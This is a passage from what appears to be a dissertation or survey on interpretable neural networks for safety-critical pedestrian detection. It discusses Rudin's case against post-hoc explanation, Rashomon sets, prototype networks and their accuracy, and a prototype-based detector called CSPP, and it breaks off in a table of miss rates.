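If an attribution map cannot show that a detector is sound, its developer can look for a better explanation or switch to a detector that needs less explaining. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for switching wherever a mistake could do serious harm. The paper, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019, became the most influential statement of the case for ante-hoc design. Its core consists of four premises and a conclusion:

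1. An explanation that matched the network everywhere would be equivalent to the network, and nobody would then need the network. Any simpler explanation is therefore wrong somewhere.
2. People who rely on the explanation do not know where it is wrong.
3. Decisions with serious consequences should not depend on an explanation with errors in unknown places.
4. A model that people can read directly is usually about as accurate as the black box, if developers make the effort to find it.

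Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. If an explanation model agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a user who cannot tell which ones has reason to distrust them all.

### Whether a simpler explanation has to mislead

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. The first premise is almost true by definition for such a model. If the model matched the black box everywhere, Rudin would have the developer deploy it instead.

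An explanation can be a true statement about part of the network's behaviour. An abductive explanation, for example, leaves out nearly everything about the network but comes with a proof that what it states is true. Simplifying therefore doesn't by itself introduce errors.

An incomplete explanation can also mislead. Rudin shows two attribution maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Someone who sees only the husky map will probably conclude that the network recognised a dog, which the map does not establish. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reply that an incomplete explanation is often sufficient, for instance when the features it shows are enough to expose a fault. But it cannot rule faults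 out, because a fault may be in the part it omits.

The second premise also needs refining. An engineer can find many of the disagreements by running the stand-in and the network on the same image and comparing their outputs. Rudin's argument gets most of its strength from errors this comparison can't detect, in which the stand-in gives the same output as the network for a different reason. Her example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Because both correlate with race in the data, a stand-in that uses race could reproduce the predictions well and would wrongly suggest that the original model uses race too.

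Crook and colleagues answer that methods with access to a network's internals can be faithful. They cite the randomisation checks that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but passing those checks is not enough to establish faithfulness.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) accept that an explanation approximates the model and so must lose information. Unlike Rudin, they conclude that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. Safety engineers already treat component reliability this way, but they need a measured figure, and Jacovi and Goldberg leave the measurement of faithfulness to future work.

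### The belief that accuracy must fall

The fourth premise contradicts a widespread belief that more interpretable models are less accurate. The best-known illustration of this belief is a chart in a 2016 call for proposals for the explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The chart shows accuracy falling smoothly as interpretability rises. Rudin points out that it is not based on data and that neither axis has units. She also doubts that anyone could draw an honest version, because comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would hardly be fair, and anyone can create a trade-off by deleting parts of a complex model.

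Rudin also objects that a chart based on a fixed dataset leaves out the gains from improving the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

The belief has still persisted. In *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, a 2021 review of interpretable image networks, Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee list a possible loss of accuracy as one of these networks' drawbacks. Crook and colleagues claim, more carefully than the chart does, that for some real-world tasks, increasing a model's performance necessarily decreases its explainability, and vice versa. The electrical grid example does not refute this claim, because the claim covers only some tasks.

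There is also a theoretical reason to expect a loss. Let $\mathcal{F}_2$ be all the functions that a developer could use, $\mathcal{F}_1$ the interpretable ones among them, and L(f) the average error of function f. Then

$$\mathcal{F}_1 \subset \mathcal{F}_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} L(f) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_2} L(f)$$

A constraint can only remove functions from the set a network can represent, so the best remaining function cannot be better than the best in the full set. The difference may be zero, however. Training on limited data may also find a poor function, and a constraint sometimes helps by preventing the model from fitting noise in the data. An interpretable detector is not always a restricted version of the detector it replaces, since designers often add layers to make it interpretable. This upper bound on the constrained network's performance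 therefore does not determine which of two actual detectors will miss more pedestrians.

### Rashomon sets

Rudin's main theoretical reply is that many problems have a great number of almost equally good models, and that some of these are likely to be simple. The statistician Leo Breiman called this multiplicity the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a Japanese film in which witnesses describe the same crime in incompatible ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

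$$R(\mathcal{F}, \varepsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \varepsilon \}$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the loss on the training data and $\hat{f}$ is the model in $\mathcal{F}$ with the lowest loss. If the loss is the share of wrong answers and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from credit scoring. FICO supplied data with 23 features of people's credit histories for a competition in explaining black boxes, because the organisers assumed that no accurate interpretable model existed. Seven kinds of model predicted loan defaults with test accuracies between 69.7 and 73.8 percent. An interpretable model was the most accurate, although the differences were mostly within the variation between test runs. A decision tree with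 seven leaves reached about 72 percent. The models also relied on different features. Scrambling one measure of debt raised the loss of logistic regression by 23 percent and that of boosted trees by 3 percent.

A simple calculation shows why a large set helps. Suppose that a share r of all the functions in $\mathcal{F}_2$ is in the Rashomon set, and that the m interpretable functions are spread through $\mathcal{F}_2$ as if drawn at random. The probability that at least one of them is in the Rashomon set is then at least

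$$1 - (1 - r)^m$$

If 1 percent of all functions are good, drawing 459 interpretable functions at random gives a 99 percent chance that at least one is good. If only 0.1 percent are good, it takes about 4,600. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that random drawing is artificial, since people don't choose decision trees that way.

They therefore prove a second result that relies on approximation instead of chance. It assumes that every good complex function has a simple function within some distance δ of it, and that functions close together have similar losses. Any ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set then contains a simple function. If 50 such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least 50 different simple functions that are nearly as accurate as the best model. Crook and colleagues object that nothing guarantees either a large Rashomon set or simple models inside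 it. The theorem provides the second guarantee, but only where the approximation assumption holds.

Whether the set is large seems to depend on noise. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Chen and colleagues study problems in which the answer is partly random, such as whether a given person will default. Noise makes complex models fit accidents in the training data, so analysts switch to simpler classes of model, in which a larger fraction of the members are good. The paper also bounds how much good models can disagree. Let D be the average share of training examples on which two different sets of predictions from the Rashomon set conflict, and let e be the best model's error rate. Then

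$$D \le 2(e + \varepsilon)(1 - e - \varepsilon) + 2\varepsilon$$

Good models can disagree on up to 43 percent of the examples when the error rate is 28 percent, roughly that of the seven-leaf tree, and ε = 0.01. With an error rate of zero, the limit falls to 4 percent. These are upper limits, and the paper gives no matching lower limit. Its experiments, on up to 19 datasets, used decision trees and linear models.

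### From credit records to raw pixels

The colour image that a pedestrian detector receives has about six million values instead of 23, and none of them means anything alone. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that the Rashomon effect may not exist to the same extent in problems without noise, and gives the example of computer vision, where an image that contains a chair always contains a chair. Driving images are not always so clear, since people may disagree about a blurred figure 100 metres away. But most pedestrians in a benchmark are easy to see, and large networks can reduce their training errors almost to zero, where the bound on disagreement between models is tight.

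Even so, image networks vary a great deal. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that changing the random starting weights or the order of the data typically produces a distinct network with nearly identical performance. Good networks can make the same predictions on the training images but differ internally or in their predictions on unusual scenes. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), which applies Rashomon sets to street-scene understanding, includes a definition of these sets based on loss over separate validation images, a sensible choice for networks that can memorise their training data.

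Rudin's argument, however, needs more than a large supply of good networks, because they may all be equally unreadable. The approximation theorem requires a class of simple models that comes close to every good detector, and nobody has found one that works directly on pixels. As a rule of thumb, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running many different algorithms and treating similar scores as a sign that the Rashomon set is large. Scores are similar on credit records, but deep networks score far higher than decision trees and logistic regression on images, so the sign is missing there.

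Crook and colleagues attribute that lead to "hidden patterns", complex combinations of inputs that predict the answer but that nobody can write down. Researchers designed image features by hand for decades, but the results in complex domains were inadequate until networks learned their own features. This history is strong evidence against replacing a detector with a very small model.

Rudin says that sparsity, her usual measure of interpretability, makes no sense for pixels. For images, she suggests that a network should reason as a bird expert does, by pointing to parts of the image and comparing them with known examples. Such a network keeps a large learned backbone, so it can also use hidden patterns. This looser definition of interpretability makes it much more plausible that an accurate interpretable detector exists, but such a detector is only partly readable. Its accuracy also has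 to be measured, because the Rashomon theorems do not predict it. Rudin reports that early prototype networks were approximately as accurate as the networks they were based on.

Researchers have since computed a restricted Rashomon set for image classifiers. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, found the full set intractable, so they trained one prototype network, froze its backbone and prototypes, and varied only the weights w that the last layer gives to the similarity scores. Close to the best weights w*, the loss is approximately quadratic, and the good models fill an ellipsoid:

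$$(w - w^*)^{\top} H\, (w - w^*) \le 2\varepsilon$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at w*. To remove a prototype that has picked up an irrelevant background, a user sets its weight to zero, which restricts the choice of models to a hyperplane. If the hyperplane misses the ellipsoid, every model in the set needs that prototype. The computation took less than 20 minutes for each of 18 combinations of dataset and backbone, and test accuracy held steady while the researchers removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes. Developers can therefore choose among readable heads. But the set is centred on the best head for one frozen backbone, so it cannot show that a readable head matches the accuracy of an unrestricted network.

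*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) bases another argument for ante-hoc design on the same multiplicity. It argues that even a perfectly faithful post-hoc explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, since another training run could produce an equally good model that works differently inside. That is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to learn about the world. It matters less to an assessor, who has to approve the particular weights installed in a car, at least until the developer retrains them. Ante-hoc design does not single out one model either, as the ellipsoid of equally good heads shows.

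### Effort, and the case for interpretable networks

An interpretable model may exist but be impossible to find in practice. Crook and colleagues point out that finding even an optimal decision tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and that a tree stops being interpretable if it grows large enough. On small tables the search is often quick, and the seven-leaf tree took 8.1 seconds to find. Designing an interpretable detector takes far longer, and Rudin agrees that interpretable models can require considerable computation and expertise.

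Crook and colleagues therefore add development time to the trade-off. They argue that when this time is fixed, better performance on some tasks necessarily means less explainability, but that more time may improve both. As a general law this is uninformative, because once a developer has found the best available compromises, improving one quality must by definition reduce the other. The argument is more useful as a guide to fair comparison. If a team takes a year to design an interpretable detector, it should be compared with an ordinary detector that another team has examined for a year, not with one explained in an afternoon with a heatmap. Rudin does not make that comparison in her paper.

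Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025) agree with Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanation but do not want to return to traditional models such as decision trees. In their viewpoint article, *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, they call for neural networks that are themselves interpretable. They argue that explanations for people should be real-time, accurate, actionable, understandable and consistent, but that post-hoc methods give systematically different explanations for the same prediction of the same model.

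Disagreement between post-hoc methods is only limited evidence against them, since two methods can correctly measure different things, as gradients and integrated gradients do. Consistent explanations can also be wrong. The requirement for real-time explanations favours built-in designs more clearly, at least over the slower post-hoc methods. D-RISE has to run the detector thousands of times to produce one map, whereas a prototype head has already computed its similarity scores by the time it produces a box.

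### Built-in interpretability as a claim to be tested

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a built-in explanation is not automatically faithful. They write, "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise", and say researchers should test that claim with the same methods used for post-hoc explanations.

Their example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that combines words according to a weight it gives each one. The weights are part of the computation, and many researchers took them as a record of which words mattered. Later studies cast doubt on this, partly by training models that made the same predictions with different attention weights. That test is not decisive, because it assumes that models with the same predictions reach them in the same way, which the Rashomon effect gives grounds to doubt. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural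 NLP*, report that studies of attention have reached contradictory conclusions, so the weights' meaning was not obvious even though they were part of the computation.

Madsen and colleagues add that "intrinsically" interpretable models are often only partly transparent. They describe a network that answers questions about a text by first generating a short program, such as one that finds certain passages, filters them and picks the largest number. People can read the program, but they can't see how the network produced it.

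Image networks have the same gap, and their designers have seldom examined it. Wickramanayake and colleagues list faithful explanations as an advantage of interpretable networks, but they found only one design in their review whose developers had tested experimentally whether its explanations were faithful to the model's decisions.

For a pedestrian detector with a prototype head, the objection applies to claims about what a prototype means, but not to the similarity scores, which the head actually uses. Labelling a prototype "leg" summarises the computation of a backbone with millions of parameters in one word. By Rudin's own reasoning, that label will be wrong for some images, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

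A prototype detector at least makes such claims easier to test, because the set of claims is fixed once training ends. If the head has ten prototypes, engineers can hide the legs in several hundred images, check whether the "leg" score falls, and run the equivalent test for the other nine. An attribution map describes only one image, so engineers would have to start again for each new image.

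## Prototype networks: deciding by similarity to learned examples

Most prototype classifiers for images descend from ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *This Looks Like That* and tested it mainly on CUB-200, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that remains the standard benchmark for such networks.

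### One photograph through ProtoPNet

Suppose ProtoPNet receives a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker at 224 by 224 pixels. An ordinary backbone with two small extra layers turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of latent vectors, so each vector nominally represents a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

The next layer holds ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, and every prototype is a vector of the same length as the latent vectors. The layer computes the distance d between each latent vector z and each prototype p, which makes 98,000 distances for one photograph. It then turns each distance into a similarity score:

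$$s(z, p) = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}, \qquad d = \|z - p\|$$

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the two vectors are identical. Close matches count for far more than loose ones. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which is the prototype's activation:

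$$a_j = \max_{z} \, s(z, p_j)$$

In the woodpecker example, a prototype from the head of another red-bellied woodpecker matched best at the bird's head, with an activation of 6.499. A wing prototype had an activation of 4.392. Because the network keeps only the maximum activation for each prototype, the decision depends on how well the head matched but not on where it was.

Finally, a linear layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results for each species k:

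$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, a_j$$

The network predicts the species with the highest score. This last step is transparent in the sense that anyone with the activations and weights can redo this sum by hand. In practice, the display shows only the strongest matches. This can mislead because two photographs can share the same strongest match and still receive different labels, as Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*.

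### How training ties prototypes to photographs

The architecture alone does not make a prototype correspond to a bird's head. Training has to do that, and it proceeds in three stages.

In the first stage, the backbone and the prototypes learn together. The training loss combines the usual penalty for wrong labels with two further terms. Let Z_i be the latent vectors of training image i, y_i its species, and P(y_i) the prototypes of that species. Averaged over n images, the terms are

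$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p \in P(y_i)} \min_{z \in Z_i} \|z - p\|^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p \notin P(y_i)} \min_{z \in Z_i} \|z - p\|^2$$

Minimising the clustering term Clst pulls at least one latent vector of every image towards a prototype of its own species. Minimising the separation term Sep pushes all the image's latent vectors away from the prototypes of other species. The only labels are species names, and neither term refers to parts such as heads or wings. The backbone may therefore form clusters around any regularity that separates the species, whether or not a person would notice it.

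In the second stage, projection, the training software replaces each prototype with the nearest latent vector from any training photograph of the same species. Each prototype is then the vector the backbone computes for one patch of a real photograph, and a user can look at that patch.

Moving the prototypes during projection can change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the highest-scoring species has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires a lead of 14 to 16 points. The theorem assumes that a prototype has no effect on the scores of other species, so developers still need to remeasure accuracy after projection.

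The third stage adjusts only the weights of the linear layer. Weights connecting a prototype to its own species start at 1, and those connecting it to other species start at −0.5. A penalty pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning by elimination, such as "this is a sparrow because it lacks a woodpecker's head". Some prototypes represent background instead of birds. Their nearest training patches usually come from a mixture of species, so software can find and remove them automatically.

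### What the main variants change

TesNet, presented by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, measures similarity with the dot product z·p instead of the distance, where z is a latent vector and p is a prototype of length 1. For latent vectors of equal length, this ranks matches by the cosine of the angle between z and p. TesNet does not fix the length of the latent vectors, however, so a longer vector gets a higher score at the same angle, as Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond L2*. Training also pushes the ten prototypes of a species towards right angles with one another, so that they do not duplicate each other, and keeps the sets for different species apart.

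*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduces ProtoPool, which lets species share prototypes because many birds have similar parts, such as a black wing. Each species has a few slots, and training determines which prototype from a common pool fills each one. On CUB-200 this reduces the number of prototypes from 2,000 to 202, few enough for an assessor to look through in an afternoon. ProtoPool also changes the activation to the highest similarity in the grid minus the average similarity, so a prototype that matches plain sky equally well everywhere scores close to zero.

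*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) drops the separate prototype vectors and makes each output channel of the backbone a prototype. At every grid position, the channels' values sum to 1, and training encourages a single channel to take nearly all of that total. A channel's presence score, between 0 and 1, is its highest value anywhere in the grid. The linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the presence scores for each class. It has no negative weights, and training sets more than 99 percent of its weights to zero. A typical decision on CUB-200 involves about ten prototypes, of which four count towards the predicted species.

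Evidence in PIP-Net can only add to a class's score, so an image with no familiar parts scores near zero for every class, and the network can abstain. Nauta and colleagues trained one version on cats and dogs and set its thresholds to accept 95 percent of pet photographs. This version wrongly accepted 0.9 percent of car photographs and 12.9 percent of bird photographs. The scoring sheet records whether a part is present but not how many times it appears, so it could not distinguish one wheel from four.

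With so many designs, it was unclear which changes had improved accuracy. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, built a common framework called ProtoPNeXt and tuned each design with the same amount of computing, 12 GPU-days per backbone. With cosine similarity, even the first settings they tried beat the best distance-based model on all six backbones. Letting the parts of a prototype shift position brought little further benefit. The original ProtoPNet, with cosine similarity and careful tuning, matched or beat more elaborate successors, so some gains credited to new architectures probably came from the similarity measure or better tuning. Several later designs represent each prototype as a probability distribution instead of a single point, which gives it its own tolerance for variation.

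### Accuracy against ordinary networks

The cleanest comparison holds the backbone and the training images constant. Wang and colleagues did this on CUB-200 photographs cropped to the bird, with the following percentages of correct answers:

| Backbone | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | TesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.3 | 77.2 | 81.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 81.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
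| ResNet-152 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 84.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.1 | 80.8 | 84.6 |

ProtoPNet is more accurate than the ordinary network on the two oldest backbones and 1.3 to 3.6 points less accurate on the others. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their own runs, where the largest loss was 3.5 points. TesNet beats the ordinary network on all six backbones. The prototype networks also have extra layers and training terms, so this result does not show that interpretability improves accuracy. On a second benchmark, photographs of 196 car models, TesNet's advantage mostly disappears on the newer backbones, where its accuracy ranges from 0.1 points better to 1.7 points worse. ProtoPNet loses up to 4.3 points there.

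Cropping makes the task easier. When Chen and colleagues trained three of their networks on full photographs, accuracy was 4 to 6 percentage points lower than on cropped ones. A pedestrian detector has to work on uncropped images because it must locate the person.

Willard and colleagues used full photographs. Their best prototype network, with a ResNet-50 backbone, reached 86.4 percent accuracy, compared with 78.7 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. But its backbone was pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, so the comparison is fair only if the ordinary network had the same pretraining. The ResNet-34 result is more informative because that backbone was pretrained only on the general-purpose ImageNet collection. The ordinary network scored 76.0 percent and the prototype network 74.4 percent. When the researchers selected the prototype network by its test score,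 as earlier papers in effect did, its accuracy rose to 75.3 percent, which halved the apparent accuracy loss without any change in the design.

Prototypes suit birds and car models because small parts distinguish the classes and members of a class look alike. Broader categories are harder. On PartImageNet, which covers 158 kinds of object, PIP-Net reached 85 percent accuracy, compared with 91 percent for an ordinary network with the same type of backbone. Nauta and colleagues had not tuned PIP-Net for accuracy on this dataset, so tuning may narrow the gap. This result is still more relevant to street scenes than the bird results are, because "pedestrian" is also a broad category.

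In medical imaging, the reported loss of accuracy is small but uncertain. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) reports 87.3 percent accuracy for the variant Gen-ProtoPNet and 88.5 percent for its ordinary baseline. Medical datasets are often too small to measure a gap of that size. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 77.6 percent for ProtoPNet in classifying breast masses, over five rounds that each used 844 original images for training and 210 for validation. The standard deviation between rounds was 2.6 points, about twice the 1.2-point gap between Gen-ProtoPNet and its baseline.

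Researchers still disagree about whether prototype networks match the accuracy of black boxes. Willard and colleagues cite several as equal or superior. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, regard comparable accuracy as an unresolved challenge and write that non-interpretable models typically do better on images. The disagreement is partly about which images are used, since the results on fine-grained benchmarks support the first view and the PartImageNet result supports the second.

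### When the network and the eye disagree about similarity

A prototype network matches a patch of a new photograph with a patch from a training photograph based only on how close their latent vectors are. Users who see the two patches paired may conclude that the network matched them because they look alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed with two experiments on ProtoPNet that patches with close latent vectors can look different, and that patches that look alike can have distant latent vectors.

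In the first experiment, they searched for faint noise that, when added to a correctly classified photograph of a bird, would move a prototype's best match to an obviously wrong place. No colour value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and people could not see the difference. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph, but after the change it matched the stomach with an even higher score. The network still named the right species in every case. As with the manipulated attribution maps, such noise is unlikely to arise by chance.

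In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues tested a disturbance that occurs in practice. They applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species and left the others alone, then gave the trained network compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs. Without compression, the similarity scores of the affected species dropped sharply and accuracy fell, although the two versions looked nearly identical. The network had apparently learned to treat compression artefacts as a sign of certain species. Its explanations did not reveal this, because they displayed patches of bird. The same thing could happen if a hospital collected most of its tumour images on one scanner and most of its healthy ones on another.

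The similarity scores stayed faithful in both experiments. The mistake was to assume that a high score meant the two patches showed the same thing.

The displayed location of a match may also be misleading. ProtoPNet's software enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws a rectangle around the top 5 percent of values. This method is reasonable only if each latent vector depends mainly on the pixels at its own position, but in a deep backbone a vector can depend on a much larger area. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* argues that existing designs localise to the entire image, even when their heat maps highlight a small region. A rectangle around a woodpecker's head may therefore mark a match that depends partly on the tree trunk.

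Schlinge and colleagues mark the location differently, using an attribution method that traces a similarity score back through the backbone to the pixels. The built-in explanation then needs a post-hoc one to show what a prototype refers to, and the assessor again has to check whether the attribution map is faithful.

### Proposed repairs

One way to give the location of a prototype match a definite meaning is to restrict how much of the image each of the backbone's latent vectors can depend on, as *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* does.

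Nauta and colleagues, who designed PIP-Net, instead blame the training terms, which assume that images of the same class contain the same parts. Their example is a set of cartoons in which two children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. A network trained to cluster by class can learn a single prototype for both the sun and the dog, because both indicate the same label. To prevent this, they first train the prototypes without labels. They make two altered versions of each photograph, for example by changing its colours, and the loss rewards the backbone for assigning matching patches in the two versions to the same prototype. Another loss term keeps the network from using one prototype for everything.

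They tested the result using the locations of bird parts that people had marked in CUB-200. For each prototype, they measured purity, the share of the ten best-matching patches that contained the same part. On a ResNet backbone, average purity on test images was 0.46 for ProtoPNet, 0.36 for ProtoPool and 0.65 for PIP-Net. With a newer backbone, ConvNeXt, PIP-Net reached 0.93. Changing the backbone improved purity more than changing from ProtoPNet to PIP-Net, which is some evidence against the view that an interpretable head can make up for an opaque backbone.

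High purity doesn't explain why the patches match. Ten patches that all contain a wing may match because of the wing's shape, its colour or its stripes. The ProtoConcept design addresses this by displaying every training patch within a certain radius of a prototype, so that the user can look for what the patches have in common. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation of why the network treats a patch as similar to a prototype.

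Developers can also select for better prototypes. Willard and colleagues scored networks on how few prototypes they used, how consistently each prototype matched the same part, and how little its matches changed under random noise. When they tuned for both this combined score and accuracy, their ResNet-50's score rose from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100, and its accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Across all their backbones, accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +1.3 points. This fits Rudin's argument that many good models exist and that some are easier to understand. But a network that resists random noise may still fail under the computed noise that moved a prototype's match from the head to the stomach. Training against computed noise helps, but Hoffmann and colleagues report that it lowers accuracy.

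Prototypes have other faults that these repairs do not fully remove. Zhu, Fan and colleagues, in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), found that prototypes still usually concentrate on redundant features, so ten prototypes may give only a few distinct reasons.

### What people make of prototypes

When Wickramanayake and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021, nobody had evaluated ProtoPNet's interpretability quantitatively. By 2025, Schlinge and colleagues offered software with 22 measures, 13 of them new. These measures help researchers compare networks, but they do not show whether people will draw the right conclusion from an explanation.

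User studies of prototype networks have mixed results. The ProtoPool paper reports that its prototypes captured more salient features than those of competing methods, and Willard and colleagues cite studies in which people found prototype networks understandable and easier to troubleshoot than black boxes. Schlinge and colleagues cite other studies in which confirmation bias made it hard for users to guess the network's prediction correctly, and they conclude that these networks are not yet reliable enough to assist people's decisions. These findings are compatible, since people can find an explanation easy to follow and still be wrong about the network. Studies that test whether users can predict the network's output matter more for a safety argument, because an assessor has to predict how the network will behave.

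Looking at prototypes reveals some faults. For a user study, Donnelly and colleagues deliberately trained a network on images with a misleading clue, and confirmed by eye that its prototypes had picked up the clue. Compression artefacts could not be found that way, but Hoffmann's group exposed them by removing the compression and measuring the similarity scores again. Someone has to suspect the artefacts before running this test.

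## A pedestrian detector rebuilt around prototypes and body parts

ProtoPNet and its successors classify photographs that each show a single bird or car. A pedestrian detector has to find an unknown number of people in one image and place a box around each. Patrick Feifel adapted prototypes to this task at the carmaker Stellantis and the University of Oldenburg, with Frank Bonarens of Stellantis and Frank Köster of the German Aerospace Center. The work began as part of KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI"), a German research consortium that set out to write a SOTIF-based safety argument for pedestrian detection, and led to the dissertation that Feifel defended in December 2025. The work includes ordinary detectors for comparison and a draft safety argument, so it is a fairly direct test of how much accuracy an interpretable design loses and how much it helps a safety assessor.

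### Prototypes between the backbone and the output

In *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Feifel, Bonarens and Köster modified an existing detector called CSP. CSP's head computes its confidence directly from each latent vector. The modified detector, CSPP (center, scale and prototype prediction), first compares each vector with four prototypes.

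Each latent vector and prototype consists of 256 numbers. CSPP computes about half a million distances per image, four at each of the 131,000 grid positions, and converts them into similarity scores with almost the same formula as ProtoPNet's. A normalisation layer rescales the scores using their average and spread in the training data. Another small layer adds the four scores at each position, using learned weights, and a final function turns the sum into a confidence between 0 and 1. ProtoPNet keeps only the best match in the image, but CSPP needs the result at every position because the position determines where the box goes.

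The training loss pulls the latent vectors of pedestrian centres towards the prototypes and pushes background vectors away. Each prototype therefore represents the centre of a whole pedestrian, not a leg or a head. Feifel and colleagues do not describe an equivalent of ProtoPNet's projection step, so a CSPP prototype is not the vector of any particular training patch.

The entire backbone remains opaque, including the layers that combine its features into the latent vectors. Feifel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and consider it reasonable, since learned features are the reason for using a network at all. The four prototypes contain 1,024 numbers, while the backbone, a standard ResNet-50 network, has more than 20 million parameters. The size of the box is also opaque. A separate layer computes the pedestrian's height from the latent vector without using the prototypes, and the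 software sets the width to 0.41 times the height. CSPP can therefore match a prototype well and still miss the pedestrian, because a box of the wrong size does not count as a detection. Feifel and colleagues found that the similarity scores of missed and detected pedestrians overlapped, partly for this reason.

### Six requirements and a traceability matrix

To follow the approach of DO-178C, Feifel and colleagues start from one high-level requirement, that the latent space of the detector shall be interpretable, and derive six low-level requirements from it:

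| | Low-level requirement | What carries it out in CSPP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The latent space has an explicit structure | Prototypes as reference points |
| 2 | Latent vectors learn features of pedestrian centres | Training that aligns them with the prototypes |
| 3 | Confidence comes from an interpretable reasoning process | Distances to the prototypes |
| 4 | The threshold for accepting a detection comes from statistics of the training data | Normalisation layer |
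| 5 | A linear step combines the contributions of several prototypes | Weighted sum |
| 6 | The size of a detection comes from the same latent vectors | Height layer |

Their traceability matrix links these requirements to four learned components (the prototypes and three small layers) and to five pieces of ordinary code, such as the distance measure and the loss. An engineer who changes the distance measure can look up which requirements to check again. The matrix marks each small layer under one requirement and the prototypes under all six, including the sixth, although CSPP computes the height without them. That link must be indirect, since training with prototypes shapes the latent vectors that the height layer takes as input.

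The matrix does less for safety than its format suggests. Its six requirements describe the design that CSPP already has. None specifies how many pedestrians the detector may miss or at what distance, so a detector could satisfy them all and still miss every child. Feifel and colleagues also exclude the backbone's parameters from the matrix, so those weights remain as untraceable as in any other network. They leave to future work the test cases for the requirements and the metrics to show that a detector passes them.

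### Accuracy in 2021, and the choice of baseline

Feifel and colleagues tested CSPP on CityPersons. The table shows log-average miss rates in percent for the benchmark's "reasonable" subset and for three others:

| Detector | Reasonable | Heavily hidden | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP as published | 11.00 | 49.30 | 6.50 | 16.00 |
| CSP as published, without centre correction | 11.40 | 49.90 | 6.00 | 18.20 |
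| CSP, simplified | 14.90 | 53.85 | 9.04 | 21.18 |
| CSPP, one prototype | 14.72 | 52.31 | 8.93 | 19.82 |
| CSPP, four prototypes | 13.78 | 49.18 | 8.13 | 20.68 |

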